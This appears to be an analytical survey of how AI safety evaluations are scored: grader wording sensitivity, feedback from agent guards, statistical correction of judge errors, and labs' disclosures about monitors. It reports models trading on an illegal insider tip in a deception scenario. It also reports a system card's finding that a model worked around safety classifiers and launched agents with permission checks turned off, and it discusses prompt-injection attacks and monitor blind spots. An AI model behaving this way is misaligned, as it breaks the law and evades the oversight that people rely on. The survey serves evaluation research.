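Rigid scoring can make a model seem more sensitive to wording than it is. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six capability benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. They first used conventional scoring rules, which extract an answer with a fixed pattern or compare the probabilities the model gives to the options. They then had Gemini 2.0 Flash compare each response with the correct answer.

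On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice benchmark, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates with the conventional rule, a standard deviation of 28 points. With the grader, the standard deviation was only 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points with the grader, which is impossible for 12 templates with so small a standard deviation. It may be a misprint for 1.7.)

Model rankings also became more stable. The table shows the average rank correlation between templates for benchmarks that allowed both methods, using the same models for each comparison.

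| Benchmark | Conventional rule | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The improvement was largest on ARC-Challenge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the rankings still varied a lot with the grader. On MATH, the grader made no difference because the conventional rule already accepted equivalent expressions. A fixed rule can therefore work well if it accepts every form a correct answer might take.

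Human labels show that some of the prompt sensitivity is real. For each benchmark, people checked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all wrong. For the other 27%, some templates led to a correct answer and others to a wrong one. On GPQA Diamond, this happened for 48% of the questions. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out, which helps explain why average accuracy is so stable.

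Replacing a fixed rule with a grader is less likely to solve the problem in safety tests. Hua and colleagues' grader only had to check whether a response matched a known answer. A safety grader usually has no such answer, and its verdicts can depend heavily on the wording of its prompt, as in Zhang's HarmBench experiment.

### Rewording the scenario

Rewording the task can also change whether a model misbehaves. In November 2025, the Aithos Foundation, which studies how AI systems make decisions, published *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, an experiment based on a well-known test of deception. In the test, the model acts as a stock trader for a struggling company and receives an illegal insider tip. The researchers created 36 versions of the scenario by changing names, punctuation, formatting or wording, and ran each version 300 times on seven models.

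Four models, from DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, reacted strongly. For three of them, the share of runs with insider trading ranged from 0% to between 70% and 88%, depending on the version. Llama 3.3 70B's rate varied widely even when only the name of its employer changed:

| Company name | Runs with insider trading |
|---|---|
| Meridian Partners | 43.0% |
| Granite Capital | 53.0% |
| WhiteStone Inc | 77.3% |
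| Phoenix Asset Management | 88.3% |

With 300 runs per version, the standard error of each rate is less than 3 points, so chance can't explain a difference of 45 points. Wording changes generally had the largest effects, but some also altered the meaning slightly. One rewrite changed a stock that "will skyrocket" to one that "should jump significantly", which makes the tip less tempting. The effect of company names is better evidence that irrelevant details matter.

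GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to trade on the tip in every version. If a model never trades on the tip in 300 runs, its true rate of doing so for that wording is probably below 1%. These models may have been too far from giving in for small changes to affect their decision. Aithos cautions that stable results in this scenario don't show that the models are robust in general.

The variation in the other four models is probably real behaviour rather than measurement error. The test checks whether the model made an illegal trade, which is much harder to misjudge than whether a text is harmful. A real trading agent would also work for a company with a particular name and receive messages in a particular style. If Llama breaks the law in 43% of runs at one company and 88% at another, better scoring won't produce a single correct rate. An evaluator can average over the wordings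 the model is likely to encounter, but the spread matters too, because each user may encounter only one wording.

The published wording may be a particularly poor guide to that average, because all four models broke the law more often with it than they did on average across the versions. Aithos suggests that the original may contain cues that encourage the trade, or that the models may have learned the behaviour from published descriptions of the experiment. Aithos Foundation's follow-up, *published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots*, found that as models improve, their remaining failures often occur on the exact prompts that evaluators use. Testing such a model with the published prompt would overstate how often it misbehaves in similar situations with different wording.

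## Does the wording of feedback change how an agent responds?

The wording of feedback can change what an agent does next, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on graders. Most experiments measure whether the agent finishes its task rather than whether it behaves safely, and several change the intervention along with its wording. The clearest safety result comes from *ToolSafe*, where attacks on an agent succeeded 7% of the time when the agent received a guard's full explanation and 26% of the time when it received only the guard's rating.

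### Five kinds of feedback

Suppose a guard rejects the backup agent's command because it uses an administrator's password. The feedback wrapper could report this in at least five ways:

| Kind of feedback | What the agent reads |
|---|---|
| Silent block | Nothing; the command has no effect |
| Bare denial | "Command not executed." |
| Generic warning | "This step may cause the task to fail. Please reconsider." |
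| Stated reason | "Command not executed: this task doesn't allow administrator passwords." |
| Suggested correction | "Command not executed. Ask the user for access to the folder." |

An agent may treat a silent block as a technical fault and try again. A bare denial rules out a fault but leaves the agent to guess what was wrong. A generic warning can make it doubt even the parts of its approach that were fine. A stated reason identifies the problem, and a suggested correction offers a permitted alternative. A reason could also help an agent trying to evade the guard, because it reveals what the guard checks for.

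The wording of feedback is separate from the control decision, which is what the system does with the agent's action. The system can let the action go ahead, block it, undo it or end the run. If an experiment allows the action with a warning in one condition and blocks it with a denial in the other, the conditions differ in both wording and control decision.

### Recoveries and disruptions

Even an accurate critic can make an agent much worse at its task. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, the critic, to predict from an agent's steps whether a run would fail. It had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it hadn't seen. They let the critic intervene up to three times per run, whenever it estimated the probability of failure at above 60%. One version undid the agent's last action and made it try again, while the other let the action stand and added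 a warning.

On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the agent MiniMax-M2.1 answered 64.0% correctly without the critic. With the least harmful of four versions of the intervention, its accuracy fell by 26 percentage points, to about 38%. Another agent, GLM-4.7, lost between 0 and 3.6 points, depending on the version.

To explain such differences, Vasudev and colleagues compare the same tasks with and without the critic. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without intervention. If the intervention rescues a share r of these failures, it adds p × r to the success rate. The other 1 − p of tasks succeed without intervention. If it spoils a share d of them, it subtracts (1 − p) × d. The net effect is:

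change in success = p × r − (1 − p) × d

They estimated these quantities in a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. The agent, Qwen-3-8B, failed 89% of the tasks on its own. The intervention recovered 12% of the failures and disrupted 56% of the successes:

0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.107 − 0.062 = 0.045

The intervention therefore adds about 4.5 points. It causes more than half of the runs that would have succeeded to fail, but few runs would have succeeded without it. It has no net effect when p equals d/(r + d), which is 82% here.

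The formula is true by definition, so a pilot is useful only if r and d stay similar on new tasks. The estimate of d is rough because only about five of the 50 tasks succeeded in a typical run. Vasudev and colleagues single out a 2.8-point gain on the full set of 202 tasks as significant (p = 0.014), but that result is also borderline. If the p-value is uncorrected, it narrowly misses the 0.0125 threshold that their own correction for four comparisons would require.

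An intervention that helps a weak agent can badly hurt a stronger one. With the same r and d, an agent that fails only 36% of tasks, as MiniMax did on HotPotQA, would lose 31.5 points. A more forceful message might raise both r and d, and whether that helps depends on how often the agent fails without the intervention.

Much of the harm seems to come from the interruption itself. Qwen-3-8B answered 57.0% of the HotPotQA questions without a critic, 51.0% with the critic, and 49.0% when the same number of interventions came at random. All the disruptions came from interventions in the agent's first two steps, when it already had the right answer. In one case, the agent immediately identified which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, but after three interventions it kept searching until it ran out of steps without answering. MiniMax left 46.1% of the questions unanswered with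 interventions, compared with 3.3% without.

### A mild warning and a sharper one

Vasudev and colleagues tested whether the message caused the harm by keeping the intervention and removing the text. The results differed by only 1.0 to 2.3 points, while the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more. The figures for GLM-4.7 are also inconsistent. The comparison gives 71.0% with a visible warning and 68.7% without, so the warning seems to help. But elsewhere the paper gives an average of 66.7% over three runs with the warning, which would suggest that the warning is harmful.

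Qwen-3-8B scored 57.0% with no critic and 52.0% when the critic's intervention ran with its warning text removed. These two conditions should be equivalent, because this intervention only adds a warning and the action runs either way. Either the silent version changed something that the paper doesn't describe, or chance can produce differences larger than the apparent effect of the text.

A second test replaced the generic warning with one meant to fit the situation. The table shows the share of HotPotQA questions answered correctly.

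| Warning | MiniMax-M2.1 | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (no critic) | 64.0% | 57.0% |
| Generic | 36.7% | 49.7% |
| Tailored | 24.7% | 54.0% |

MiniMax lost another 12 points with the tailored warning, which is well above the detection limit. Qwen's gain of 4.3 points is below that limit. The wording therefore probably mattered for MiniMax, but it isn't clear which part of it did.

The generic message told the agent that "this action may lead to task failure" and asked it to reconsider. According to the main text, the agent's own model wrote the tailored warning after reading the task, the history and the flagged action. But the appendix shows a fixed message that begins with "STOP", states the predicted probability of failure and tells the agent to try a different approach. If MiniMax received that fixed message, the test compared a mild generic warning with a sharper one, so it provides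 little evidence about tailored explanations.

### Denials with and without a reason

*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly et al., 2026) varied what an agent learned after a guard blocked its tool call, while keeping the guard's rules and its decisions about which calls to block fixed. The guard is a program that checks each tool call against a policy written in the formal language Lean and blocks every call the policy forbids. In one condition, the agent learned only that its call hadn't been executed. In the other, it also learned which rule it had broken and received a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange. Five Qwen models, ranging from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 customer-service tasks once per condition.

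| Outcome | Bare denial | Rule and hint | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied actions that the agent later carried out properly | 34 | 48 | 0.02 |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% | 0.13 |
| Runs in which a model grader found a policy violation | 5.6% | 6.5% | 0.30 |
| Denials after which the agent repeated the forbidden call | 30% | 22% | Not reported |

Of the differences between the two kinds of denial that have a reported p-value, only the increase in recovered actions is statistically significant. Without any guard, the agents completed 72.7% of the tasks. The drop to 68.9% with a bare denial is significant (p = 0.007), while the drop to 70.9% with a rule and hint is not (p = 0.21). However, the experiment doesn't establish that adding the rule and hint improved task completion, because the direct comparison between the two kinds of denial has a p-value of 0.13.

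The extra recoveries also explain only part of the apparent gain. Across 1,390 runs per condition, the agents completed about 28 more tasks with the rule and hint, but the number of completed tasks that included a recovery rose by only 10, from 25 to 35. The remaining difference may come from fewer wasted attempts or from chance.

Four of the five agents completed more tasks with the rule and hint, by 2.2 to 5.8 percentage points. The biggest model, with 27 billion parameters, fell from 75.9% to 71.2% (p = 0.16), but chance certainly played a large part in that drop. Its outcomes differed between the two conditions on 73 tasks. In 51 of these, the guard had denied nothing in either run, so the feedback can't have caused the difference. The simulated customer's replies and the agent's own sampling varied from run to run.

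Wording had little opportunity to affect safety in this experiment, because the program stops every forbidden call however the message is worded. Feedback could still affect violations that the formal policy doesn't cover. The model grader flagged slightly more runs when the feedback included the rule and hint, but that difference is well within the noise. Sankar and colleagues always gave the rule and hint together, so it is unclear which of them helped the agents recover.

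### Feedback instead of stopping the run

A guard can also end the run as soon as it finds an unsafe action. *ToolSafe* compares this with returning the guard's analysis to the agent and letting it continue. The table shows the results for a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, with TS-Guard as the guard in both cases.

| Response to an unsafe action | Successful attacks | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
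| No guard | 56.16% | 26.87% |
| Stop the run | 0.95% | 20.79% |
| Return feedback and continue | 1.16% | 42.78% |

Feedback protected the agent almost as well as stopping the run did, and it let the agent complete twice as many tasks. This is a good reason to let agents continue, but it is weak evidence about the effect of wording. An agent can't finish a task after the guard ends the run, so stopping alone could explain much of the difference in completed tasks. The version that stopped runs also had an additional filter on the agent's input.

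A smaller experiment in *ToolSafe* comes closer to isolating the effect of the text. It used the same guard with a Qwen2.5-14B agent and varied how much of the guard's output the agent could read. The full output contains a safety rating, an analysis of the history, and judgements of whether the user's request is harmful and whether the action follows an attacker's instruction.

| What the agent received | Successful attacks | User tasks completed | Harmful requests refused |
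|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 86.5% | 52.3% | 42.0% |
| Safety rating only | 26.0% | 52.5% | 79.5% |
| Full output | 7.0% | 58.1% | 95.5% |

The attack and task figures come from Agent Security Bench, where attackers hide instructions in the results of the agent's tools. The refusal figures come from AgentHarm, which has 176 harmful requests, so the full output led to about 28 more refusals than the rating alone. *ToolSafe* gives no significance tests, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

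This is direct evidence that the content of feedback can affect safety. It doesn't show that phrasing matters when the content stays the same, because the full output includes information that the rating doesn't, such as the fact that an instruction came from an attacker. *ToolSafe* also adds its feedback to the agent's context and warns that agents sometimes fail to take it into account. The text has more influence where protection depends on the agent's response than it does with LeanGuard.

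*StepGuard* instead hides the guard's reasoning from the agent. Every guard in its tests returns the same message, a request to reflect and revise the action. When TS-Guard was used with this message, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 6.2% of the time, compared with 1.2% and 1.8% for the two agents that received TS-Guard's full output in *ToolSafe*. This fits the idea that explanations help, but the comparison is only suggestive because the agents were different.

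Feedback can't help if the guard that gives it approves the unsafe action. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested an agent on 45 ordinary computer tasks with added hazards, such as unrelated browsing history that the agent should leave alone. The guard blocked suspicious actions, gave a brief reason and allowed two retries. Unsafe completions fell only from 17 to 15, and safe completions stayed at 28. One unsafe run became safe, and the guard ended one unsafe run and one previously safe run after the agent used up its retries. In the other 15 unsafe runs, the agent could finish only because the guard let its actions through, so a better explanation of the blocks would probably have changed little.

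### An experiment that isolates the wording

To measure the effect of wording, a lab has to change only the text of the guard's message and keep its verdict and the control decision fixed. It could run the agent until the guard first blocks an action, save the conversation and the state of the environment, and then continue from there many times with each version of the message. Every continuation would share the same history, which removes the kind of variation that LeanGuard's largest model showed before any denial.

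The messages should separate the parts of feedback that existing studies combine. Four versions would cover a denial alone, with a reason, with a suggested correction, and with both. A silent block would show what the agent does without a message, and a neutral message of similar length would show the effect of extra text. Each version needs several paraphrases. If the agent's behavior differs as much between two paraphrases of the same reason as it does between a denial with a reason and a denial alone, the phrasing matters as much as the content.

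The lab should include harmless actions that the guard blocked by mistake, because feedback on those can derail a run that was going well. It can test the control decision separately by keeping the message the same and changing whether the system blocks the action, undoes it or lets it run.

Task success alone is a poor measure of safety, because an agent that asks for access to the locked folder and one that disguises its use of the password may both complete the backup. The lab should therefore record whether the agent asks for permission, gives up, repeats the blocked action or tries to hide it, and use a program to check the final state for harm. A rule-based guard is preferable for the later steps, because a model might judge the agent's revised actions inconsistently, and its errors would be hard to separate from the effect of the message.

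If agents complete about 70% of tasks and the runs are independent, a lab needs roughly 8,200 runs per message for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-percentage-point difference in completion rate. Sankar and colleagues had 1,390 per condition. Starting runs from shared blocked actions should reduce the number needed considerably, because every run would then contain the feedback the lab wants to test.

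## Can human labels correct a grader's errors?

Human labels can correct a grader's average error if people label the tested model's own responses and the grader's template stays the same. If a lab uses labels of another model's responses instead, the correction can make a comparison between models worse. Even a valid correction can give a less precise estimate than the human labels alone.

### From a labelled sample to a corrected rate

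The lab first calibrates the grader by comparing it with people. It draws a random sample of responses, people label each one harmful or harmless, and the grader judges the same responses. Comparing the two sets of labels gives estimates of the grader's sensitivity and specificity. The lab can then solve the formula for the measured rate to find the true rate:

corrected rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

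This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The numerator subtracts the false-positive rate, and the denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless responses at the same rate. When J is 0, the verdicts contain no information about harm and the formula is undefined.

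In the earlier example, a tested model with a true rate of 10% measured 13.5% with the original grader wording and 27.5% with the stricter one. Both correct to the same figure:

- **Original wording:** (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 0.085 / 0.85 = 10%
- **Stricter wording:** (0.275 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75 = 0.075 / 0.75 = 10%

The correction removes the effect of the wording if the lab knows the error rates exactly, but in practice the lab has only estimates. The correction also applies only to the overall rate, so the lab still won't know which verdicts were wrong.

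### How many labels a correction needs

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval for the corrected rate. It rests on this variance:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the measured rate among n graded responses and θ is the corrected rate. The specificity q₀ is estimated from m₀ responses labelled harmless, and the sensitivity q₁ from m₁ responses labelled harmful. Grading more responses shrinks only the first term. Because of the division by J², the interval widens quickly as the grader gets weaker.

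In simulations with 1,000 graded and 200 labelled items, these intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals calculated from the raw verdicts almost always missed it. Lee and colleagues also give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. This example is favourable because the corrected rate is zero and a rate can't be negative, so the lower half of the interval is cut off. With the same grader and a measured rate of 50%, their formula gives a width of about 21 points.

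A lab can narrow the interval by choosing how many labels to spend on each kind of response. For a fairly accurate grader, the best split is roughly:

harmless labels / harmful labels = (1/measured rate − 1) × √(false-positive rate / miss rate)

For the original wording, this gives a ratio of about 4.5 harmless responses to each harmful one, or 164 harmless and 36 harmful out of 200. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each kind first, to get rough error rates for the formula. In a safety test, however, nobody knows which responses are harmful until people have read them. If the true rate is 10%, people would have to read about 360 responses to find 36 harmful ones. Picking them from the responses the grader flagged would be quicker, but the sample would then include none of the harmful responses the grader missed, so the grader's sensitivity would look perfect.

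A lab could also skip the grader and report the rate people found in the sample. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected grader gives a more precise estimate than this. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal and the lab can grade unlimited responses, both must be at least about 93% when the true rate is 10%, and just over 99% when it is 1%. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, met this condition, but GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

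### Release thresholds

Sometimes a lab only needs to show that the rate of harm is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calculates the rate that the grader would report if the true rate were exactly at the limit, then subtracts a margin for the uncertainty in the grader's error rates. Suppose the limit is 15% and the lab accepts a 5% risk of passing a model that is over it. People have labelled 200 responses, 20 of them as harmful, and the grader has judged another 1,000.

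| | Original wording | Stricter wording |
|---|---|---|
| Expected measured rate at a true rate of 15% | 17.8% | 31.3% |
| Highest measured rate that passes | 14.3% | 26.3% |
| Measured rate | 13.5% | 27.5% |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

The true rate is 10% in both columns, and both corrections are valid. The model fails with the stricter wording because that wording makes the grader less accurate, so 200 labels leave too much uncertainty. Even with correction, a lab that uses a poor template will therefore need more labels or be unable to clear some safe models.

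Feng and colleagues tried the method on SafeRLHF, a dataset with human safety labels for a small model's responses. When the grader was reliable, the method cleared safe models more often than a test using only the human labels. Methods from the family described next usually did even better.

### PPI++

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, starts from the human labels and uses the grader to adjust them. The improved version, PPI++, also decides how much weight the grader deserves:

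estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate on the other responses − grader's rate in the sample)

Suppose people find that 8% of the sample is harmful. The grader flags 12% of the sample but 13.5% of the other responses, which suggests that the sample contains slightly less harm than the rest. With a weight λ of 0.55, PPI++ raises the estimate from 8% to about 8.8%. If the grader is poor, λ falls towards zero and the estimate stays roughly at the human result. The Rogan-Gladen estimator has no such fallback, because with a poor grader it divides by a J close to zero.

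The table shows approximate 95% margins of error, in percentage points, calculated with the variance formulas for the same 200 labels and 1,000 graded responses.

| Method | Original wording | Stricter wording |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 | ±4.2 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±4.5 | ±8.0 |
| PPI++ | ±3.0 | ±3.7 |

Grading an unlimited number of responses would reduce the Rogan-Gladen margins only to 3.7 and 7.1 points.

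*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, using a tenth of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide on average with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen. But by the usual formula, the labels alone, fewer than 50 per comparison, would give intervals of about 24 to 26 points. These weak graders therefore seem to have added nothing, although PPI++ limited the damage they did.

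In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) gives a rule of thumb that a grader is worth including if the squared correlation between its scores and people's is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. In the example, the squared correlation is 0.56 for the original wording and 0.25 for the stricter one. Arawjo's software does not apply the correction with fewer than 15 human labels. Arawjo also warns against skipping the correction even when a grader agrees well with people. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding from raw scores was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

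When labels are scarce, a lab can also restrict its estimates of the grader's sensitivity and specificity to plausible ranges, though this introduces some bias if the ranges are wrong. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all responses alike. Estimating separate error rates according to the grader's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative.

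Unlike Rogan-Gladen, PPI++ needs a labelled sample with the same mix of harmful and harmless responses as the rest. In the example with the original wording, 10% of responses are harmful, but PPI++ would estimate about 26% if a lab deliberately made half of its labelled sample harmful. Rogan-Gladen would still give 10%, because all it takes from the labelled sample is the grader's error rate on each kind of response. A lab might therefore be tempted to measure those error rates once and reuse them for every new model.

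### Labels borrowed from another model

Reusing error rates is safe only if the grader makes the same errors on both models. Suppose a second tested model also has a true rate of 10%, but the grader with the stricter wording finds its harmless responses slightly easier to judge. Specificity is 0.85 on this model instead of 0.80, and sensitivity is still 0.95. The measured rate is:

0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 23%

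The lab has no labels for this model, so it uses the first model's specificity:

(0.23 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75 = 4%

The two models are equally safe, but the lab would report 10% for one and 4% for the other. The raw rates were 27.5% and 23%, so the correction widened a false gap from 4.5 points to 6. When the lab applies the same error rates to both models, the corrected gap is always the raw gap divided by J. If the raw rates put two models in the wrong order, this correction can therefore never fix the order, and it makes the gap between them look larger.

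Fiedler derives the size of the error, where each difference is the second model's value minus the borrowed one:

error = [true rate × difference in sensitivity − (1 − true rate) × difference in specificity] / J

In the example, this is −0.90 × 0.05 / 0.75, or −6 points. When harm is rare, nearly all of the error comes from specificity. A lab that checks for the difference in advance needs about 900 labelled harmless responses from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap in specificity. With that many labels, it could instead calibrate the grader separately for each model.

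Fiedler tested shared calibration on the MMLU-Pro exam questions, so the results concern accuracy rather than safety. In biology, Gemma's true lead over Qwen was 4.8 points, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts had put Qwen ahead. The table shows the results of correcting the verdicts.

| Method | Estimate of Gemma's lead (pp) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's labels used for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
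| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting both models' scores with labels from Qwen's answers made a wrong estimate much more extreme, with an interval that firmly excluded the true value. The grader's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Using separate labels for each model removed the false confidence, but Gemma's J was so low that the Rogan-Gladen interval became useless. With the same total number of labels as the shared correction, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at three times its true size, and its interval also excluded the true value. PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled questions when the grader is this weak, so a sample that happened to favour Gemma could explain the overestimate. A second grader produced the same pattern.

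Shared calibration also failed in mathematics, where the failure was harder to anticipate because the difference between the grader's J values was small enough to be due to chance. The models were almost equally accurate, with a true gap of 0.3 points. The raw verdicts put Gemma 4.6 points behind, and the shared correction widened that to 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ estimated a deficit of 0.9 points, and its interval included the true gap. A lab comparing two versions of its own model is likely to face a near-tie like this.

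### Disputed definitions, rare harms and new templates

Correction brings the grader's rate into line with the labelers' judgments, including any mistakes or biases they have. In the backup example, the corrected rate would depend on whether labelers counted every attempt to use the password or only successful use. More labels would make either rate more precise, but wouldn't show which definition the lab should adopt. Lee and colleagues assume that labelers agree or have a rule for settling disagreements, and Feng and colleagues describe subjective tasks such as safety as an unsolved problem for their method.

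When harms are rare, a labeled sample may contain too few of them to measure a grader's sensitivity precisely. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares eight automated graders with human labels on 1,040 responses to attacks, of which people judged only 48 to be successful. HarmBench's grader missed 21 of the 48, which gives a sensitivity of about 56%, but with so few cases the 95% interval runs from roughly 42% to 70%. OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35 of the successes and wrongly flagged 45 other responses. These errors nearly canceled out, so its reported success rate of 5.6% happened to be close to the human figure of 4.6%.

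The most serious harms may be far rarer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) finds that some harmful outputs are too rare to appear in ordinary tests but would still occur among the huge number of responses a deployed model gives. If one response in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 labelled responses has only about a 10% chance of including one. It is also hard to measure false positives precisely enough. If people label 3,000 responses as harmless and the grader flags none of them, the lab can conclude only that the false-positive rate is probably below 0.1%, which is ten times the rate of harmful responses in this example. The study gets more harmful examples by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweighting the results, but it still relies on a grader to recognise them.

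A correction also stops being valid when the lab rewords the grader template. If the lab applied the original wording's error rates to the 27.5% measured with the stricter wording, the "corrected" rate would be 26.5%. *JudgeSense* found that even rewordings meant to preserve the meaning can change more verdicts than a repeat run does, so a lab can't assume the old error rates still hold.

Human labels often remain usable after a lab rewords the grader's template. Fiedler points out that a lab can run a new grader on responses people have already labelled, and it can do the same with a new template. The lab needs new labels if the rewording changes the definition of harm, or if the tested model or type of attack has changed. It also needs them if staff kept editing the template until the grader's verdicts matched the existing labels, because the grader would then look more accurate on those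 responses than it is on others. Feng and colleagues recommend choosing the grader on one labelled set and estimating its error rates on another.

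## What do AI labs disclose about their graders and monitors?

AI labs publish some of what outsiders need to judge their graders and monitors, and show other parts only to selected reviewers. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version of Anthropic's risk report to write *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

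Most of what labs disclose about their graders and monitors appears in system cards and risk reports. A system card comes with a new model and reports its test results. A risk report gives a company's argument about how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. An outsider can correct a score in either document for grader error only if the lab gives the grader's sensitivity and specificity on the tested model.

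### System cards

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra names the monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and describes disagreements between the monitor and the grader that help explain Astra's lower monitorability scores. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. In the change log, OpenAI tells readers to consider those results alongside the remaining failures, the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

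In a separate safety summary, OpenAI reports that Astra handles unsafe requests better than Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. Reporting both is useful because a model that had only become more cautious would handle unsafe requests better but refuse more harmless ones. The comparison still depends on the grader making similar errors on both models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has sections on possible blind spots in its automated behavioural audit and on signs during training that the model was thinking about its grader. The two names refer to one model with different safeguards, and each section states which version Anthropic tested. The card also reports that adding the safety instructions from Anthropic's chat service improved the model's handling of harmful requests. That comparison varies the tested model's instructions, so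 it doesn't measure how much the grader's wording matters.

Comparisons between companies need more care. Anthropic generally takes other developers' figures from their published results or public leaderboards and runs some of the tests itself, so two numbers in the same chart may come from different graders or prompts.

The card also gives a rate that depends on a monitor. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and occasionally launching other agents with permission checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If every case the monitor caught was genuine, the true rate is:

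true rate = detected rate / sensitivity

A monitor can miss cases, so the model's true rate of a behavior can be higher than the detected rate. A detected rate of 0.01% would mean a true rate of 0.02% if the monitor catches half of the cases, and 0.1% if it catches a tenth.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, so the September card describes its previous models. The table lists some of what the two companies' 2026 documents contain.

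| Document | Month | Information about scoring or monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, monitorability release | April | Most of the test data, code for the metric, a change to the scoring rule |
| Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) | August | How internal monitoring works, evaluations of the automated monitors, limitations |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card | September | Version tested, possible blind spots in the audit, signs of grader awareness |
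| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra card | September | Name of the monitor, cases where the monitor and grader disagreed |

### Changes in scoring

A lab that changes its grading method has to make clear which scores come from which method. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 at first described a change to the grading of BenchCAD, a capability test, that the published scores didn't use yet. A reader trying to reproduce those scores would have used the wrong method. Anthropic corrected the description in the card's change log on 25 June.

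OpenAI changed the filter for its monitorability tests in April 2026. Guan and colleagues report that it also added results for the full set of tests, scored with the new filter, to the existing system cards of o3 and three GPT-5 models. Rescoring older models is better than only marking their scores as out of date, because it lets readers compare old and new models using the same filter.

The announcement charts GPT-5.4 Thinking's results on the public part of the tests, and says the filter used matches the one in the original 2025 paper. The model's system card covers the full set of tests with the new filter. If the scores differed, a reader couldn't tell how much of the difference came from the filter and how much from the choice of tests.

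### METR's review of the monitoring evidence

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Part of the argument is that safeguards would probably prevent such harm. Anthropic calls this "likely" for misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain contexts, and "somewhat likely" for unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour more generally. An appendix describes two kinds of safeguard: automated monitors that read records after the event, and measures that can block an action.

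Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The withheld examples therefore lowered the reviewers' opinion of the monitoring but did not change their overall conclusion. That conclusion will be harder to defend as models become more capable, because it will depend less on the models' limited capabilities and more on the monitoring, of which the public evidence gave too favourable a picture.

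The review is limited evidence about the monitors. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. Its feedback led to minor changes that didn't alter any conclusions.

Earlier in the year, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and received a version with five passages that were missing from the public one. METR's main disagreement was about how well the alignment assessment would detect a misaligned model.

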